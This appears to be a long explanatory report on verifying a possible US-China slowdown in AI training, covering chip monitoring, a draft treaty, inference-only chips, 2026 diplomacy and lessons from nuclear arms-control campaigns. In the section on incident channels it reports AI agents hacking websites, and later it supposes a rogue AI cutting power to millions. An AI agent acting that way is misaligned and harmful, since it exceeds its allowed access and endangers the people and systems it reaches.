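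| Analog sensors | Estimate total computing from measurements such as power use, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work | Unsolved problems; probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation |
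| National intelligence | Gather evidence through spies, hacking and intercepted signals | States already do this |

They expect that governments could get around all the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. They also warn that a regime could perfectly verify compliance with a technical rule without anyone knowing whether the rule makes people safer.

Layers of verification are most valuable when they fail independently. If each layer had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, three independent layers would catch 87.5 percent of violations and six would catch 98 percent. But whistleblower programmes and interviews might fail together, because a state that picks loyal staff and frightens the rest can defeat both. The three layers closest to being ready may therefore offer much less protection than three independent ones would.

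### What engineers have demonstrated

Ansari has made the most systematic assessment of readiness, sorting 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari based the ratings on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with what connections, for billing. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. If 1,000 jobs included five secret training runs, and the software misclassified 5 percent of both the secret runs and the legitimate jobs, it would wrongly flag about 50 legitimate jobs.

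On-chip meters, which would count a chip's operations and could stop it at a limit, are at an earlier stage. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip would each check for a valid licence. Ansari calculates that 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. A second design would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything going in and out of the AI chip. The third and cheapest option would adapt counters that H100s already contain, but engineers built them to find faults, and someone determined to cheat could interfere with them.

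Ansari cites an assessment that no working prototypes of on-chip meters exist, and an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about the separate processor. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. The estimates are compatible if retrofitting avoids the wait for owners to buy new chips, but fitting millions of devices is much harder than designing and testing one.

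According to Ansari, the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. These include on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. Ansari suggests making tampering with hardware visible, as the IAEA's seals do, which is an easier goal than making it impossible.

Human inspectors can make up for some of the missing verification technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies. They would use the companies' existing monitoring systems to read, but not change, internal messages, code and records of computer use. The article argues that they could probably enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. But the inspectors would be ideally placed to steal the companies' best ideas, which makes this an extreme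 case of the trade-off between transparency and security. The proposal also would not cover undeclared laboratories.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the full text of a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The example run is 500 times the upper limit. Some models that anyone can already download also exceed it. Training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, according to the draft's estimates. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms will make systems trained just under the limit more capable.

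Nobody would be allowed to keep chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, so a small unregistered cluster could break the rule on approval fairly easily. It would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations and break the ban.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would find existing chips, track new ones and check how their owners used them. At first, the coalition would rely on intelligence agencies, police, sales records, whistleblowers and inspectors with continuing physical access, while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring. Scher and colleagues believe this would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will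 does not exist. The treaty would also mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, and it could expose sensitive information and create new opportunities for authoritarian control.

The draft treaty would limit chips and, because algorithms keep improving, also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. The research ban would be by far the hardest part to check. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to look for forbidden ideas mainly through interviews and whistleblowers. Szilard could not get even a few laboratories to keep quiet in 1939, and although this ban would have the force of law, it would cover far more people. The two parts of the treaty support each other, since a ban on large unmonitored clusters would make forbidden ideas harder to test at scale. But the longer the treaty lasted, the more it would depend on the research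 ban.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that countries stop making chips that can train new AI models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run existing models. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones became available. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, says the new chips would run only approved models, so even someone who stole or smuggled them could not use them to build more advanced AI.

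Inference-only chips would be distinct from chips that can train models, much as reactor fuel is distinct from weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors could check what kind of chip a factory made instead of watching what every chip did for years. The main technical doubt is whether someone could find a way to train models on inference-only chips, just as someone with the right plant can enrich reactor fuel further. The pause depends on nobody finding one.

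Some of the hardware exists. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point to chips with one model's weights built permanently into the circuits. They say few customers want these chips now because new models replace old ones so quickly, but that a pause would solve that problem. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that one such chip, Taalas's HC1, has already been manufactured. But Taalas built it for speed, so its existence is not evidence that it would resist a government determined to train on it.

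Fithian and his co-authors think the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, then after ten years the example run would need only two or three chips for 100 days, and no inspectorate could find them. If the pause slowed the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.5, the run would need about 2,500 chips.

The old chips are the other difficulty. Krueger reports that the team's analysis suggests governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of them. If there are 20 million old chips and one cheater holds the 20,000 that governments miss, completing the example run with those chips would take about two years today, but 80 days after two years of threefold annual improvements.

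Fithian told Nautilus that chips leave long paper trails, since businesses report buying them to claim tax deductions. Those records should help a government find chips that its own companies own, but they would help much less if the government itself were hiding the chips.

While the old chips remained in use, inspectors would have to verify that nobody was training AI on them. Fithian says the tools for this are still being developed and will probably take some time to become reliable. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets demanding conditions for confidence that such checks would substantially slow training. Inspectors would have to account for more than 95 percent of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs thoroughly enough to limit hidden messages to less than 0.01 percent of the channel's capacity. Meeting one of these conditions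 might be enough, but the author knew of no prototype that met any.

In Mint, Fithian and his co-authors admit that the pause also needs a thorough census of chips, strict monitoring of factories and patience from the US and Chinese governments. The pause could turn the developers of approved models into monopolists unless governments regulated them. The proposal would allow "scientific preserves" where researchers could still use training chips for declared work, which would reduce the harm to science but give inspectors more to check.

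### Scattered and hidden training

Sceptics doubt that anyone could verify a halt if a government were determined to evade it. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, says in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that America lacks the technology to be confident China had stopped. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that even the executive who proposed slowing AI development in September 2026 conceded that the two countries might not be able to achieve a verifiable limit.

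A cheat could spread training over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might collectively carry out a large run. Their example run would take 29 such groups today but only four in two years' time. Using more sites slows communication and involves more people who might talk, but inspectors still could not safely ignore medium-sized data centres. MIRI was still studying the problem in April 2026, when it published *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a summary of research to come.

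A government could also build a secret data centre. Scher and Thiergart doubt that others would reliably find it, so they prefer to track chips from the factory. Tracking suits new chips well, but for chips that buyers already own or have smuggled, it depends on the accuracy of the first count. It also depends on controlling the factories, and China is trying to build its own chip industry.

If algorithms keep improving, training runs may become too small to police, a threshold that *Is a pause enforceable* calls a "breakdown point". *How to Catch a GPU*, which the same post introduces, says that a cheat who needs fewer chips can divert them more easily, but finds no particular cluster size at which control of the supply fundamentally breaks down. Even so, a regime that catches most diversions of 16,000 chips might miss most diversions of 200.

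Setting a low threshold early would leave more room for error. *AI breakout time* argues that existing models speed up work on their successors, so a higher threshold gives a violator a better starting point and everyone else less time to react.

Ansari's figures imply that on-chip meters would take between five and a half and eight years to become widespread. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the example run would need about 340 chips after five and a half years and about 22 after eight. The meters would therefore arrive too late to enforce a ban on that system by themselves, and governments would first have to slow progress using inspectors, records and spies. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing may not remain this concentrated for much longer than the meters would take to develop, so governments that wait for better technology could lose the bottleneck they need to install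 it.

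## What governments did about AI in 2026, and what negotiators expect

Inspectors can count chips only where governments let them in, so every plan for verifying an AI agreement depends on diplomacy. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither publicly accepted a limit on how powerful a system it may build.

### How the talks lapsed and restarted

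Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a 2023 summit that their governments should discuss AI safety, and officials met in Geneva the following year. Seth Center, who led the American delegation, recalls in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese were courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports private complaints that China had sent mainly diplomats and general policy officials. The United States also showed reluctance to cooperate when it hosted a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco a few months after the Geneva meeting and did not invite China.

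In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the defence journal War on the Rocks (2026). This was probably easy to agree to, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision.

The dialogue lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office, and the two governments argued mostly about chips. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, an Economist article in Hindustan Times, American officials wanted a round of talks devoted to AI before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. After many delays, they had to fit AI into trade negotiations between the US treasury secretary,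 Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling these talks the first AI dialogue, presumably meaning the first under the trade mechanism.

Attaching AI to trade talks can help keep the AI dialogue going, because both governments have strong reasons to continue those talks. But quarrels over tariffs and chips could then disrupt the AI dialogue too. A dispute over another issue has already halted nuclear talks between the two countries. American and Chinese officials held consultations on arms control in November 2023, but China later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

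### Two accounts of the September agreement

The US and Chinese governments each published an account after the Washington summit of 24 and 25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two texts, which are nearly identical in substance. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, as well as a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council said "in November 2026".

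The two governments disagreed about what to call the subject. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so if the governments ever wrote binding rules on "SI", either could claim that the rules did not cover ordinary AI systems.

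The Chinese account of the presidents' meeting also included a principle that AI must stay under human control and a call to work together to prevent its misuse. Bessent described the American aim more narrowly, as moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

Neither text defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. The second question is hard because responsibility for AI is scattered across agencies in both governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least seven Chinese ministries and agencies with a stake in AI, plus the armed forces, and finds that China still has no body clearly empowered to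 evaluate the risks of advanced AI. The American evaluation process, which began with an executive order in June 2026, is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies want to lead it.

### What the 1963 hotline did

War on the Rocks classifies the September steps as confidence-building measures because they don't restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of power or provide for verification or enforcement. It compares them with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

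The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful for decades. The United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The hotline led to a 1987 agreement on risk reduction centres in both countries. On 11 September 2001 the Americans used the centres to reassure the Kremlin that their heightened defences were not aimed at Russia, and in 2013 the two governments extended the centres' role to cyber incidents. In October 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, though such a link can't make the recipient act on a threat or a reassurance.

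An AI channel could help in similar emergencies. According to War on the Rocks, false intelligence produced by an AI system brought the two countries close to war in spring 2026, while American forces were fighting Iran. OpenAI has admitted that its AI agents, which carry out tasks online on their own, hacked into several websites. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate.

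A telephone call may not be enough, because a guilty government would also claim that it was an accident. Suppose American agents break into a Chinese power company, and Beijing initially sees a 30 percent chance that Washington ordered it. Suppose too that Washington would call to deny responsibility after 80 percent of accidents and 60 percent of deliberate attacks. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the attack was deliberate, given a call, is

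(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 24 percent

The call barely changes Beijing's estimate. Suppose Washington also sends records from the company that ran the agents, and that Washington could produce convincing records after 80 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of deliberate attacks. Beijing's estimate would then fall to about 4 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the channel's value depends heavily on the evidence governments can send through it. Much of that evidence belongs to private companies, and a government can't report an incident until the company has noticed and disclosed it.

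The American and Chinese armed forces have rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but the two governments have no comparable rules of conduct for AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), officers met in November to review how both sides had followed the military rules over the past year. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month.

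Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its forces that it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks adds that abandoning a measure in this way can give useful early warning.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier Washington had announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that China's official summary of the meeting called for greater coordination on AI safety and human control of the technology but did not mention the chip dispute.

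At the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to watch it and be careful. His objection to global rules does not rule out bilateral ones, but he also opposed anything that would "control or stifle" AI, as a cap on training surely would.

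A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites China's state news agency, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

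Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general approved an offensive and a thousand drones then chose their own targets, the offensive would satisfy this later description, because a person launched it. It would still violate his earlier one, because the drones would be making military decisions without anyone's involvement. The Czech report raises the same question of whether a commander would have to confirm each attack or only the operation as a whole. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has answered that question or explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

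If both governments confirmed a precise version in writing, it would count as arms control because it would limit the use of weapons. It would be extremely hard to verify, because an inspector examining a drone could not tell whether a person would supervise it in a war.

| Date | Step | What it asks of the two governments | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Statement on nuclear weapons | Keep the decision to use them in human hands | A limit on use, with no means of checking |
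| May 2026 | Agreement in Beijing to restart talks | Meet | Preparation for confidence-building |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Confidence-building measure |
| September 2026 | Incident channel | Communicate about AI incidents | Confidence-building measure, once it operates |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | Keep people involved, to an unclear extent | Arms control if both confirm it in writing; so far an oral claim by one side |
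| November 2026 | American limits on renting chips abroad | Nothing jointly; Washington imposed them | Nonproliferation |

Progress after September was slow. In November The Straits Times said the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a mechanism for reporting incidents, which is weaker than the September promise to establish one. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to compare best practices for testing advanced models before release. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the dialogue. In early December it was still unclear whether that round had taken place.

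In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the Chinese and US governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such an agreement would go beyond communication by requiring companies to change what they do.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry gave that warning on 4 December. Beijing had itself proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking. So each government is practising nonproliferation on its own while the two discuss confidence-building, and the American controls may make those discussions harder.

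### The rest of the world

Other governments have had more chances to discuss AI than to influence what the United States and China do about it. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI and a regular global dialogue open to every member state, but neither body can impose rules. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The United States and China can each veto any action the council might take on those risks.

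One of the sites that OpenAI's agents hacked was an Australian government data portal. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on connects only Washington and Beijing, so it would not help Australia unless one of them passed on a warning. The American chip rules also affect third countries by restricting whom data centres there may serve. In both cases, decisions made elsewhere affect people who have, at most, a chance to be heard. Supporters of the all-affected principle want them to have much more of a say than that.

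A bilateral channel could still protect outsiders, because everyone would benefit if it prevented a war between two nuclear powers. Two governments can also usually agree faster than 193. These are reasonable arguments for starting with two, but much weaker ones for leaving the others out permanently.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development. In the same proposal he called for blocking sales of chip-making equipment to China and cracking down on chip smuggling, on Chinese companies' use of remote data centres and on "distillation", extracting data from a rival's model to train one's own. The Economist puts China's computing power at about a seventh of America's, and these measures would reduce its share further. Chinese state media called the plan a ploy to hold China back.

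Their suspicion resembles that of the Soviets, who saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve an American lead. Amodei has the opposite worry, that Chinese companies may pull ahead if American ones slow down. Each fear is reasonable if the other side does not slow down too, so the proposal depends heavily on verification.

A shared AI slowdown by the United States and China would most resemble SALT, the negotiations that produced the superpowers' first limits on strategic weapons. Western governments controlled exports to the Soviet Union throughout those negotiations, so export controls do not rule out arms control. But the Soviet Union could build all the missiles it wanted without Western parts, whereas China still wants foreign chips and equipment. It would be negotiating over AI with a country that was trying to cut off its access to them.

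Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On the day Amodei made his call, Sam Altman of OpenAI told Fortune that a deal would deserve a Nobel peace prize and would not be hard to write, since "this is like a one-page document". One page would be enough for a promise like the nuclear statement of 2024, but a limit on training would also have to specify how to measure computing power, who may enter which data centres and what happens after a violation.

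Center doubts that American alarm will persuade China to slow down. He thinks Beijing may see it as an opportunity for Chinese companies to sell their models around the world while the United States struggles with safety. He also thinks China should take the alarm as a warning about its own systems, which he estimates are only a few months behind America's.

Some Americans oppose limits on AI even if China accepts them. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks, crisis channels and a consensus on military AI, because none of these would constrain American development. It warns that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began as talks. The Center for American Progress, which urged the two governments to discuss loss of control in September, did not expect a treaty either. People who disagree about what the September steps should lead to could still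 accept them, which is probably one reason the steps were possible.

### What the negotiators think

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, interviewed people Shapira introduces as the top arms control negotiators. They published the results as *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Jeremie Harris doubts there will be a treaty because verification would be difficult and the Senate would have to ratify it.

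The Senate is a serious obstacle because ratifying a treaty takes a two-thirds majority, so 34 senators can block one. But several agreements never needed that majority. The 1963 hotline was set up by a memorandum that took effect on signature, Congress approved the SALT I limits on launchers by ordinary majorities, and Barack Obama joined the 2015 Iran deal without a treaty vote. A later president can easily abandon such an agreement, as Trump did with the Iran deal. Ratification doesn't prevent withdrawal either, since the United States also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties, both of which the Senate had approved. Harris's argument therefore applies to a formal treaty but not to every kind of limit.

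Negotiators' testimony is most valuable on what they have seen themselves, such as how domestic opponents attack a draft or how a delegation behaves when it has no authority to agree to anything. It is less reliable as a forecast about AI and China. ECFR notes that China has barely any nuclear risk-reduction agreements with the United States, so even very experienced American negotiators will have done most of their successful work with Moscow. They may also underestimate how quickly politics can change. The superpowers' 1972 agreements provided for no inspectors, but by the end of the 1980s each country had the other's monitors living beside one of its missile factories.

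The choice of interviewees also matters, because people the interviewer knows, or a group of mostly retired people, may give more uniform answers than the profession as a whole would. "Top" describes the negotiators' standing, not how Gladstone chose them. Arms control specialists don't all think alike. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue for planning limits early, because AI companies can change global security faster than governments can write rules.

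The Harrises do not seem to be looking for reasons to avoid an agreement. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* cites Jeremie Harris's position as a sign that people hostile to China can come to favour treaties with it once they understand the risks of AI. That makes his doubts somewhat more credible, though readers would still need to know whom he and his brother asked to assess them properly.

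People who have recently talked to Chinese researchers tend to be more hopeful. In April 2026 three American policy specialists, two of whom had worked on security for the US government, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing how people might lose control of advanced AI. Their paper, *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), concluded that there was a basis for structured talks that would serve both countries. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes long-running unofficial talks with experts from Tsinghua University that survived periods of high tension because of mutual interest rather than trust. Despite his disappointment in 2024, Center has noticed more Chinese researchers taking the risks seriously and China's leaders speaking about them more openly.

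These accounts have their own selection problem. The Chinese experts who agree to meet American visitors are probably more interested in cooperation than the officials who run China's AI programmes, and the visitors went there to argue for cooperation. Such meetings can show that some influential people in both countries understand the danger similarly, but not what either government would give up.

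The hopeful and doubtful practitioners disagree mainly about the value of measures short of a treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but he also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave the president room to approve talks. Asia Society expects a flexible, multi-layered process lasting at least a year or two. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own progress on safety without a binding agreement.

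Parallel steps do not require Senate approval or inspectors, but they can reassure a rival only if the rival can see them. Publishing safety test results might reassure a rival, while a private promise to be careful would not.

Several people expect that a disaster would make more cooperation possible. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told The Economist that agreement on concrete joint steps such as a working group "might also need some accident or crisis". Jeremie Harris imagines a rogue AI cutting off power to 93 million people for a month and killing two million, after which Trump would deal directly with Xi. The Cuban Missile Crisis offers some support, since the hotline followed within a year. But a hotline needs only equipment and two willing governments. Leaders who wanted to stop AI training after a disaster would also need a way to check that training had stopped, and they would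 have to use whatever tools engineers and diplomats had prepared before the disaster.

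## What campaigns achieved and what the public says it wants

Presidents and diplomats negotiated the nuclear treaties, but some of the pressure to negotiate came from people with no official role, including parents, doctors, clergy and survivors of the atomic bombings. Historians disagree about how much difference this pressure made. The dispute matters for AI because giving the public a right to be heard achieves little if governments can safely ignore what people say.

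### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

After the Bikini test contaminated a Japanese fishing crew in March 1954, Japanese women started a petition against the bomb that eventually gathered 32 million signatures, according to the introduction to *The Power of Protest* (Wittner, 2004). The historian Lawrence Wittner mostly credits protesters for governments' restraint with nuclear weapons. He thinks leaving them out of that history would be like telling the history of civil rights laws without the civil rights movement.

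His best evidence comes from officials. When the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, Dwight Eisenhower complained that testing was "not evil" but that people had come to believe it was, and the United States and Britain stopped too. In November 1961 John F. Kennedy doubted that he could ever test in Nevada again, for domestic political reasons. He later asked Norman Cousins, co-chair of the campaign group SANE, to use a meeting with Nikita Khrushchev to help clear the way for a treaty. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, mainly credited SANE and another group, Women Strike for Peace, for the treaty. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that it was primarily the result of "world opinion".

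These statements deserve some weight because officials usually prefer to take credit themselves. But world opinion includes more than protest, and Kennedy had other reasons to want a treaty after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Scientists and doctors in St. Louis gave the protesters evidence. Fallout contains strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats much like calcium, so it collects in growing teeth. The researchers asked parents to donate their children's baby teeth and collected 320,000, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*.

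Accounts of the survey often mention a fifty-fold rise in strontium-90. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much of it in their teeth as one born in 1950. But children born in 1963 kept their baby teeth until about 1969, so this figure could not have influenced the treaty. The Missouri Encyclopedia gives the thirty-fold rise since 1951 that the survey announced in 1963. It also suggests that the survey probably contributed to Eisenhower's halt in testing, but this is doubtful because the halt began before the survey had any results. The survey's clearest contribution came later, when the physician Eric Reiss presented its findings to the Senate in support of the treaty.

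This fits a pattern described by the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who joined anti-nuclear protests as a student and wrote his doctoral thesis on whether such protests made any difference. Knopf (2018) concludes in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* that protesters can put arms control on the agenda and help a president win ratification, but have little influence over the details in between. Eisenhower, for example, was willing to discuss arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as Atoms for Peace. Protests in America and abroad made his administration put the issue of nuclear testing first.

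The dispute over inspections, rather than the protests, determined the details of the 1963 treaty, but the partial test ban stopped most of the fallout that had frightened parents. Religion Online's *Why Peace Movements Fail* says the protesters helped make the treaty possible, but that much of their energy had gone into that one goal.

### The Freeze

The next big American campaign began with a defence researcher, Randall Forsberg. In 1979 several peace groups were asking the United States to unilaterally stop making nuclear weapons. As Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree". She then wrote a proposal for a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

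In November 1980, 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on a freeze supported it. Ronald Reagan, who promised a military build-up, won 33 of those towns, and 30 of the 33 also backed the freeze, according to the historian Henry Maar in *A Force to be Reckoned With*.

The campaign peaked in 1982. That March, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings supported a freeze. In June nearly a million people marched in New York, and campaigners delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million names to the American and Soviet missions at the United Nations. In the autumn, voters in nine of ten states approved freeze referendums. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, says about 18 million people voted in total, 10.7 million of them in favor.

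The Reagan administration took the freeze campaign very seriously. Its communications director, David Gergen, recalled a widespread view within the administration that the freeze was "a dagger pointed at the heart" of its defence programme. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, chaired a group from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies whose members were to travel the country arguing against the freeze. One White House aide wanted to adopt the word "freeze" to win over part of the movement. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to instigate the campaign, though the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said the FBI and CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

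Congress never enacted a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour of one in 1983, but the Senate rejected it. Reagan won re-election in 1984, and the campaign dwindled.

### Did the Freeze change policy?

Wittner thinks the campaign achieved much more than this suggests. In April 1982, soon after senators proposed a freeze, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Within a few years he signed the INF Treaty.

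Others doubt that protesters had much to do with it. George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that his side had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and succeeded through strength. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, reports that the historian John Lewis Gaddis made a similar argument, but that Mikhail Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American military power had intimidated them. Both sides had a stake in their accounts, since Bush was defending his own record and few leaders would admit that fear had driven them to a treaty.

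Bromley and Rosenberg's *After Exterminism* questions whether protest removed the missiles from Europe. They left only after anti-nuclear protest had been defeated politically in every country concerned, and the initiative came from Moscow. Even the campaign group NuclearBan.US, in *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty*, denies that American nuclear policy changed at all between 1981 and 1984.

Knopf's distinction between agenda and details explains much of this disagreement. The Reagan administration had wanted to finish modernising its weapons before it negotiated. The Freeze made it start talks sooner but did not stop it from building the weapons. The political scientist Steven Miller had warned in *Nuclear Arms Control* that the White House could find itself in strategic talks before it was ready, just as protests in Europe had forced an early start to talks on intermediate-range missiles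 in 1981.

Those European talks also show that protest can matter years after it has faded. Partly to calm the protesters, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the Soviet Union would scrap its intermediate-range missiles and NATO would not deploy its own. Most observers thought he wanted a stalemate. But Gorbachev accepted in 1987, which horrified several Western leaders, and the administration could not easily reject its own offer. Its arms control director, Kenneth Adelman, said, "We had to take yes for an answer". Bernard Baruch's plan had also looked designed to be refused, and Stalin refused it. A government that makes such a proposal risks having it accepted, so campaigners may gain something by extracting even an insincere one.

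Wittner argues that Gorbachev said yes because he had absorbed the ideas of Western campaigners, whom he met often and whose advice he sometimes took. For instance, he stopped insisting that a missile treaty also limit Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defences. He presumably had other motives too, including the cost of the arms race, but if Wittner is even partly right, Western protesters had more influence in Moscow than in Washington.

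Some historians claim the reverse, that Moscow influenced the protesters. Nehring and Ziemann (2012) discuss the allegation that a politician in direct contact with the Soviet government controlled West Germany's peace movement from behind the scenes. They accept that Soviet records contain a lot about propaganda, but object that historians have only guessed at its effect.

Knopf also tested the effect of protest statistically and found that it was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control (*Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, 1998). The test covers one country during one long rivalry, so it is weak evidence about how other governments respond.

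### A ban without the nuclear powers

Hiroshima survivors were already campaigning in 1946, and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons meets their basic demand. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. Knopf explains that its supporters expected this but hoped a large vote for a ban would strengthen the feeling that nuclear weapons are illegitimate, as earlier campaigns had tried to do with landmines and cluster munitions.

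Before the treaty, its supporters held meetings that taught diplomats what a nuclear war would do. Knopf speculates that these meetings may have reduced the danger of war more than the treaty has, at least in the short run, because leaders have to be taught how destructive the weapons are. His idea is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can tell whether better-informed diplomats have prevented a war.

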